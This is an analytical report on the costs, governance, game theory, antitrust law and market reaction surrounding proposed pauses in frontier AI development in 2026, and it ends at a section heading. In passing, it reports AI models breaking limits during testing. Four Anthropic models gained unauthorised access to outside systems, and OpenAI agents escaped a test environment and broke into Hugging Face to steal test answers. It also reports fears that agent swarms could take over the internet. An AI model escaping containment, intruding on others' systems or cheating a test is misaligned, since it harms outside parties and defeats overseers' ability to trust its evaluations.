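The total covers about nineteen years, but half of it falls in the first four and a quarter. A year of revenue at the third-quarter level would come to $67.8 billion, about $3 billion less than the first year's payments. Anthropic told investors in the original filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

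If revenue grew by 20% a quarter, less than half the latest rate, it would total about $109 billion over the next four quarters, leaving $38 billion after the $70.7 billion in commitments. If a pause held revenue flat for the first quarter and growth then resumed, the total would be $91 billion, leaving $20 billion. Anthropic could still pay for its compute, but it would have about half as much for staff, marketing and everything else. A six-week pause would cost less, particularly if existing products continued to attract customers.

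Anthropic also has large reserves, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion before the share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had raised $91.6 billion before fees, more than the $81 billion first reported, because the banks had used an option to buy extra shares. Business partners bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. Together with Mowshowitz's figure, that makes roughly $248 billion.

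With that much cash, Anthropic could come close to covering its commitments and other operating costs to the end of 2030 without any revenue growth. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would total $288 billion over the period, or $536 billion with the reserves. After $452 billion in commitments, about $84 billion would remain, or $20 billion a year. Other operating costs currently run at about $22 billion a year, excluding the donation charge.

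This calculation makes a long pause look more feasible than it is, because a company that stopped improving its models for four years would lose customers to competitors that kept improving theirs. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has contracted for. However, cash is not the main constraint on a pause of a few weeks.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic based its compute purchases on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that he expected actual growth to beat about nine times in ten. If the company has kept to that rule, a pause would have to slow growth severely before Anthropic could no longer afford its compute commitments. Amodei also warned that customers would go to competitors if Anthropic bought too little compute and ran short of capacity.

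### What Anthropic told investors about risk

The risk factors section of Anthropic's filing, which lists the main dangers to its business, runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length alone proves little. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

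Anthropic's filing disclosed some less common risks. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the uninsured harm would be an externality.

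Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on building the best frontier models. It acknowledged that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It wrote that its existing safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In the November update, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress, and reaching it would bring further safety requirements.

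Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company under Delaware law with a stated public purpose besides profit. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the statement most relevant to a pause. There, the company tells buyers that it is "required to balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty gives its directors grounds to delay, restrict or withhold a profitable model.

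Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, except for a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He describes Anthropic's business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A month after the filing, Anthropic nonetheless announced a six-week delay to its next pretraining run without waiting for its competitors. The filing was therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic would pause briefly, though it may be more useful for predicting longer pauses.

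### What the warning does legally

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstates or omits something important. If Anthropic had presented itself as an ordinary profit-maximising company and then withheld a model worth billions in sales, buyers could have argued that it had misled them. Its warning that profit is only one of its aims makes that argument much harder. The website The State of AI contrasts the statements in the filing, which Anthropic makes under threat of liability, with its earlier public statements about danger, which had few downsides for the company and helped its reputation.

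Despite this protection, a company can still be sued for describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic did disclose in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. The warning also does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic tells buyers that its directors may give up profit, but the directors decide when.

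Delaware law generally protects those directors from challenge over how they balance profit against the public benefit, provided they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome and did not make a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve. A six-week pause after a security failure would very probably meet this test. A shareholder might have a better case against a pause of several years with no clear reason or plan to end it.

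Investors can also respond by paying less for the shares. In June, as Anthropic prepared its sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. There was little sign of this in November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had estimated two days before trading began, and they closed at $88.91 on the second day. Buyers may have accepted the chance of lost profit, or doubted that Anthropic would ever give up much.

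### Who can order a pause

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only Class A to the public. The table shows how the company separates control from ownership.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
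| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

Dario Amodei and his managers can pause training as part of running the company. The board of directors could overrule them by ordering or forbidding a pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. The founders control the election of the remaining directors, and almost every other shareholder vote, through a single Class F share. Even if every holder of Class A shares voted against them, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

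Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the IPO. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (The Information) cites two people familiar with the plan, who said the new share would help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders could also give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged, without losing control.

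Anthropic's share structure is the basis of the argument that it can pause without fear of its investors. In an ordinary listed company, an investor who thinks managers are wasting money can buy shares, win over other holders and replace the board. Shareholders put this kind of pressure on BP, which reversed a plan to produce less oil. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market still could not replace Anthropic's board. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term work from demands for faster returns, but objects that it concentrates authority over AI in a very small group.

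The structure protects the founders' decisions whether they pause or continue, so its value for safety depends on their judgement. The Trust is supposed to be a check on them, but its power is uncertain. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on a board of seven, and that the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust's governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

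A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do, and that the company has no clear account of how it would decide to stop building larger models. The delay in November counts against the first claim, at least for short pauses. The second claim is harder to answer because Anthropic chose the length of that delay.

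The founders will lose control of Anthropic if their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. A pause that relies on the founders' support could therefore need other people's support in ten years, when Anthropic will still be paying for compute.

### Pressure from suppliers, lenders and customers

Shareholders without control can still sell their shares. As Zinner notes, trades between investors do not change how much money Anthropic has already raised. A lower share price would matter only if Anthropic wanted to raise more.

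Suppliers have more direct influence. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with three cloud companies set minimum payments that total $276.2 billion, or about 31% of all its commitments. Google is due $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft the remaining $44.9 billion. According to Sean, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Mills reports that failing to meet some obligations could also put Anthropic in default on others. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and the company could lose access to its computing equipment. Anthropic would keep paying during a short pause, so nobody could use these terms against it.

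Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders and sources of credit. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers finance to help it pay the rent, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion, which left Anthropic able to request a further $10 billion in financing from it, down from $20 billion. Both companies bought Class N shares, which carry no votes. But a supplier that disliked a long pause could refuse to lend more than its contract required, or insist on harsher terms when Anthropic next needed to change an agreement. Anthropic's cash makes it less dependent on such help than it was in the spring.

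Customers can apply pressure without contract terms or votes, by leaving. The longer a pause lasted, the more of them would leave as rivals released better models, and no arrangement of share classes can prevent this.

### Employees

A company that pauses also needs its researchers to stay. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that they may leave. The post is about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. A pause would most harm the people who train frontier models. They would lose their projects, and perhaps their status or jobs, while competitors would be eager to hire them. Many have worked at the company for years and could rally their colleagues against the decision.

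The post's main evidence is the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make that decision last. A board that ordered an unpopular pause might face the same difficulty. At Anthropic, the staff would also have a formal role if the founders needed the staff's Class E votes to overrule the Trust.

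Losing researchers during a pause could make it harmful as well as expensive, because they would take with them knowledge and skills that could speed up a rival's work. A careful company could lose its lead and help a less careful one. If managers expect this, they have a reason not to pause.

Owning shares strengthens employees' incentive to oppose a pause. If a year-long pause reduced the share price by 20%, an employee with $2 million of stock would lose $400,000, possibly more than a year's salary. One commenter on the post recommends paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the company stopped developing stronger models. Another suggests buying back the shares staff already own. Both remedies would make staff more willing to accept a pause, but a buyback would use cash that the company might need during one. A short pause may not lower the share price, since Anthropic's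 shares rose on the news of its delay.

The post also proposes early notice, a regularly updated restructuring plan, and paid leave, for several years if necessary. Commenters add that every employee could have a "pause role", a safety project to join when training stops. One doubts that a large company could redirect its staff within weeks, while another replies that software companies reorganise all the time and that the people who run servers or prepare data could carry on much as before. Paying researchers to stay idle becomes less effective over time, because rivals can train new researchers or use AI to do more of the research.

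The post admits to almost no knowledge of how these companies govern themselves, and its argument assumes that most researchers would rather continue, though some would not. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September, warning that the company was not acting responsibly. A refusal to pause gives employees like him a reason to leave, so a company with many of them could lose staff whether or not it paused.

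The threat to leave also depends on what competitors do. If only Anthropic stops, a researcher who wants to train larger models can go to OpenAI or Google. If all three stop, that researcher has far fewer places to go, which is one reason the post recommends that companies agree to pause together.

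## The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

Outsiders proposed a joint pause before the companies did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technologies that could threaten humanity, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* No developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to mistrust, since no company could be confident that the others would follow.

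Dario Amodei gives a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception, cheating or cyberattacks. If he is right, a pause is worth more now than in 2023. But the mistrust Felstead describes remained in 2026, and most of that year's proposals were attempts to get around it.

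### What the companies asked for

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. The company disclosed that its Claude models already wrote more than 80% of its code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the main proposal, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made stopping conditional on several well-funded developers, in several countries, agreeing to stop on the same terms. Anthropic also wanted each developer to be able to check that the others had stopped.

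In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A week later, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and quoted a tally that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

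The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That made the statement easy to sign. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further, writing that no developer had solved safety well enough to continue at full speed for much longer and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted by Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*).

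Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
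- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean a slowdown in which training continues but companies take enough time to make their models safe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Musk, who runs a rival developer within SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also agreed by the evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

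Some critics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June proposal came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares.

### Why the signatories would not stop alone

The people who made these proposals gave competition as their reason for not acting alone. The July statement describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change which company led without giving society a chance to deliberate, and could leave everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let companies do safety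 work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Coordinating a short pause saves a company less money than this suggests. In the earlier example of a six-week pause, lost customers accounted for only $0.48 billion of the $2.58 billion cost, and the company would still bear most of the rest if its rivals paused too. The companies must therefore be more worried about a larger loss later, if a rival uses the six weeks to take and keep the lead.

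In April, before any of these proposals, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not simply agree to stop, since all four said AI was an imminent danger. By September, all four had publicly agreed on the direction. A simple game helps explain why this agreement was not enough.

### A two-company game

Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from the next generation of AI. Each must decide whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance. The probability of a disaster that destroys the prize is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does and 5% if neither does.

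A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning × 100 × the chance of avoiding disaster. For example, a company that races against a paused rival can expect 0.8 × 100 × 0.85 = 68.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 47.5 | 17 |
| Company races | 68 | 40 |

A company gets more by racing whatever its rival does, 68 instead of 47.5 if the rival pauses and 40 instead of 17 if the rival races. So both companies race and get 40 each, although each would get 47.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios used the same term for the AI companies' situation. A promise to pause doesn't solve the problem, because a company that believes its rival's promise gains 20.5 by breaking its own.

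So far the companies care only about the prize. But a disaster could also destroy a company's existing business, or kill the people who run it. Let D be this further loss to each company. The expected payoffs become:

- both pause: 47.5 − 0.05D each
- both race: 40 − 0.20D each
- one races: 68 − 0.15D for the racer and 17 − 0.15D for the other

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.10D exceeds 20.5, that is, when D is above 205. If the rival races, pausing is better when 0.05D exceeds 23, that is, when D is above 460. A company should therefore race whatever its rival does if D is below 205, pause whatever its rival does if D is above 460, and match its rival if D is in between.

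In the middle range, a company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. With D at 250, a company that pauses gains 4.5 if the rival also pauses and loses 10.5 if the rival races, so it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 70% likely to do the same. With D at 400, a 13% chance is enough. Public promises can help here because neither company gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

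A real company's D depends on how much it already has to lose. A firm worth $1 trillion that is competing for a further $400 billion has a D of 250, so it should pause if it trusts its rival. A newcomer worth $50 billion competing for the same prize has a D of only 12.5 and should race regardless of what the established firms do. If the prize grows to $1 trillion, the larger firm's D falls to 100 and it should race as well. Executives who also count the harm to the public would have a much higher D than their shareholders.

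### How much the winner takes

In the game, the winner takes everything, and many of the fears behind the calls for a joint slowdown rested on the same assumption. Roussel and colleagues vary this assumption in a model of two countries that compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A country can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which carries none. Its decision depends on how far ahead it is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

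They find the same three situations as in the two-company game and a fourth that arises when one country is ahead. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. This could also happen between companies, and would be a problem for an agreement that only the largest developers joined. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are level.

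A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when it is less certain who would win. The next table applies each change separately to the two-company game. In the second row, the race is less predictable, so a company that races alone wins only 65% of the time. In the third, it still wins 80% of the time, but the winner gets 60 and the loser 40.

| Version of the game | Always race if D is below | Always pause if D is above |
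|---|---|---|
| Original | 205 | 460 |
| Less predictable race | 78 | 205 |
| Loser gets 40 | 1 | 52 |

Companies have almost no reason to race when they share the prize, and the market in late 2026 was close to that. Anthropic earned about 63% of the two companies' combined third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI earned about 37%. If the second-best AI company continues to do well, the companies have much less to fear from a pause than they suggest. Their fears make more sense if AI that builds better AI would let a small lead grow until nobody could catch up.

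Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in a country's own interest if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, and they cite surveys and expert statements as evidence that this fear is growing. Their result depends on the assumption that a pause removes the risk entirely. If some risk remained, as in the two-company game, a country would have to fear catastrophe more for a pause to be in its interest.

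### Watching the rival

Real companies can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it, which can make a race safer or more dangerous depending on what they see. In an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, the risk of disaster rises when competitive pressure increases and when developers know too much about one another's progress. A company that learns its rival is level with it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

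Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race in which companies can instead see whether their rival has stopped. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and once a firm has stopped it cannot start again. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. A firm prefers to continue as long as:

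proportional increase in its profit > chance of disaster

The gain in profits and the risk of disaster are both measured over the same short period of development. The firm should continue if another month of work would raise all its later profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, but it should stop if the gain has fallen to 2% and the risk has risen above 2%.

When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it assumed, too optimistically, that its rival would advance no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone. The race also never ends before the point where a monopolist would stop, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the two points are close together in several versions of the model. However, these firms count only their own profits,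 so even the monopolist goes further than is best for society.

If a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. With faster detection, they always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, so they go past the safe point. The average overshoot is at most proportional to the delay in detection.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other, since either may suspect that its rival would never stop. In a version of the model where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did, both race to disaster when trust is low and almost always stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and faster detection can even make stopping less likely, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

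The two models suggest that companies should tell one another whether they have stopped, but not how far they have got. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, stopping is permanent, while a real company can resume after six weeks. A company therefore gives up less by a first pause than it would in their model, and the pause is weaker evidence of what it will do later.

### Catching up after a pause

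The models so far treat lost time as a lost chance of winning. But a company's supply of compute usually keeps growing during a pause, so it has more when it resumes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what the company could do with it. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and a developer normally uses half of it to make its models more capable. After a one-year pause it has four times as much compute as before, so it can repeat its original path with a quarter of the usual share:

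share needed = usual share ÷ growth in compute during the pause = 50% ÷ 4 = 12.5%

The company can use the other 37.5% for safety research or for customers, but it still reaches every milestone a year late.

To catch up, it has to spend the extra compute on capabilities instead. Suppose that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, an example that Gan gives, and that development would have taken 18 months without a pause. If the company pauses for p months at the start and then uses its normal share, his equations put the finish at month T, where:

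2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(p/12) − 1

After a 12-month pause, the company finishes in month 23.2, about five months late. After a six-week pause, it finishes about two and a half weeks late. A paused company can therefore make up more than half of the lost time, but only if it gives up the extra safety research it could have done after the pause and someone keeps paying for more compute.

Gan mainly studies how the extra time affects safety. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, judges that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, and Gan uses that figure. He then looks for a policy that keeps the monthly risk near 1% and delays no milestone by more than a year. One policy that can meet both conditions puts all compute into safety research at first, then follows the normal development path while all spare compute still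 goes to safety. The total risk falls to 8%, under a cautious assumption about how productive safety research is.

Under that policy, customers would have no service for two years and would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five. Companies would have no sales during those two years, and Anthropic would need about $232 billion, nearly all of its reserves. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, another version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

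These percentages rest on one group's guesses, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Gan's model also represents the rival only by the one-year limit on delay. But unlike Fudenberg and Koh, he includes the danger that models already in use can cause a catastrophe. A pause does not remove this danger, so a company that stops training and does no safety work may gain little.

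### Chinese developers

Most of the proposals would begin with American companies, and opponents say Chinese developers would then overtake them. Leavy (2026) stated this view in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised the same objection the day Amodei's essay came out. Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar debate about stopping.

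Amodei accepts part of the objection. He wrote that the lead of American companies limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that lead. The objection therefore matters much more for a long pause than for a short one.

The American lead over Chinese models seems to have been about six months in late 2026. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) compared scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, had a score that an American model had first exceeded on 23 April. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and thinks the nearest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A six-week pause would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a one-year pause would probably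 use up all of it.

American companies could also regain some of their lead after a pause if democracies keep their advantage in compute. Anthropic argues that this advantage is substantial and calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. The essay *America First* speculates that a joint slowdown in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. The case for racing depends on how much a lead in AI is worth, which is unclear, just as the two-company game depends on how much the loser keeps. A country that would lose little by coming second has little reason to accept a higher risk of disaster.

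An agreement with China would remove the objection, but the companies have less control over that than over any other part of Amodei's plan. He wrote in his November essay that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful in emergencies, but it is far less than an agreement on the speed of development.

### Competition law

An agreement among American companies to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the same form, since rivals would agree not to develop or release products.

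Courts distrust agreements between competitors to hold back because they tend to raise profits at customers' expense. In the two-company game, both companies expect to earn more when both pause, so a judge might suspect that a pause would also come at customers' expense. The extra profit comes from a lower risk of disaster, but a court would have to rely on the companies' own estimates of that risk.

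The legal danger depends on how companies organise the pause. Felstead examines three versions of the scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test:

| Form of pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
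| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High |

Binding commitments, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pause trustworthy but also legally risky, because they would all help to prove in court that an agreement exists.

A safety justification might not help, even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harm. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too dangerous for an industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

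Governments could solve this problem fairly easily if they wanted to. If a law required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, they could obey it without conspiring with anyone. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. The US competition agencies could also publish guidance, and have opened an inquiry into how to treat collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center asked them to presume that joint AI research and testing is lawful. That presumption would help companies share safety tests but would not obviously cover an agreement to stop.

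A general exemption would also carry risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". Even Felstead, who wants companies to be able to coordinate, opposes a general exemption and recommends a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. One such condition would be that an outside body sets the length of any pause, since companies that set it themselves could extend the pause for profit.

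### Verification

A company that agrees to pause also has to know whether its rivals are keeping to the agreement. Training takes place in large data centres that are hard to hide, but an outside observer may not be able to tell training from inference. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to address part of this problem. They would work inside each company, as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and report whether it follows its own safety commitments. They could see training plans and talk to staff, so they would probably notice a large training run within days. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such fast detection can determine whether a race stops. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and there is no sign that Chinese developers would accept a similar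 one.

Detection deters a company from cheating only if it loses more by getting caught than it gains by cheating. In the original two-company game, a company gains 20.5 by racing while its rival pauses. A penalty above 20.5 is enough to deter it if it is certain to get caught, but the penalty has to exceed 41 if the chance of getting caught is only 50%. For a prize of $400 billion, that is $164 billion, far more than companies are likely to promise one another in a contract. A government could impose a penalty of that size or stop the training directly, which helps explain why the employees addressed their statement to Washington.

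The required penalty is smaller if the companies also fear a disaster. With D at 250, neither company gains by cheating, so verification only has to reassure each that the other has stopped. How strict the checks need to be therefore depends on how worried the companies really are, which is unclear from their public statements.

### Pausing first and inviting others to follow

A company could avoid some of these problems by pausing alone for a limited time and resuming if its rivals do not follow. Irving (2026) defends this plan in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company would announce that it had stopped training frontier models, or stopped all capabilities research, and would move the staff to safety work and products. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits every developer.

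Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against companies stopping alone. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises the alternative Alexander wants to keep open, in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that people who openly want to dominate AI have the same plan in practice, since both groups race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. The plan also depends on having a lead. American developers are so close together that there would be little time for safety work at the end, and racing to gain that time would leave everyone with less of it beforehand.

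The two-company game gives a rough idea of when Irving's plan is worthwhile. If two firms worth $1 trillion each compete for a $400 billion prize, D is 250, and each firm's expected payoff is −10 if both race and 35 if both pause. The difference of 45 is equivalent to $180 billion, so a six-week trial pause that costs $2.58 billion pays for itself if it raises the chance of a joint pause by about 1.4 percentage points. This leaves out the risk that the rival uses the six weeks to take a lasting lead, but even at ten times the cost, the trial would need to raise the chance by only about 14 points.

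Such a pause also carries less legal risk than a contract, although a court might still ask whether companies that stopped one after another had a secret understanding. Sacks argued for it more bluntly in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour.

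The plan's weak point is the decision to resume. A rival could announce a pause but define it so loosely that little work stopped, and the first company would have to judge whether that counted. Irving notes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. He makes this objection to the alternative of promising to pause only if others do, but it also applies to his own plan, since the first company must decide within weeks whether its rivals have really paused.

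## The stock market on 14 September 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown on a Saturday and his rivals supported it the same day, so the New York stock market could not react until Monday 14 September. Share prices depend on expected earnings, so Monday's trading gives some evidence of which companies investors thought a slowdown would hurt and which it might help.

### Who lost and who gained

The selling began in Asia, then spread to Europe and New York. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) reported that investors feared a slowdown would harm companies throughout the industry and limit the spread of AI. APA's *Europas Börsen schließen tiefer* (2026) reported that technology shares in Europe fell by an average of 3.5%. The table gives closing prices from these two reports, The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) and Choe's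 *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026).

| Group | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| US chipmakers | Nvidia −3.3%, AMD −4%, Micron and Sandisk about −5% |
| Asian chipmakers | SK Hynix more than −6%, Samsung more than −4%, TSMC −1.2% |
| European chip companies | Infineon −7.7%, STMicroelectronics −6.5%, ASML −6.1% |
| Owners of stakes in AI developers | SoftBank −10.7%, SpaceX −2% |
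| US software companies | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% |
| Share indexes | South Korea's Kospi −3.3%, Nasdaq Composite −0.6%, S&P 500 −0.5% |

More stocks rose than fell in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, lost 1.3% early in the day and recovered more than half of that loss by the close. South Korea's index did much worse because two chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, make up so much of it.

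Shares in several of the largest buyers of chips rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that at mid-morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6% and an index of chip companies was down almost 6%. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, because they dominate the communication services sector, which closed 2.79% higher according to *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026). It is less clear how Microsoft ended the day, because it belongs to the technology sector, which closed 1.67% lower.

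### What an event study can infer

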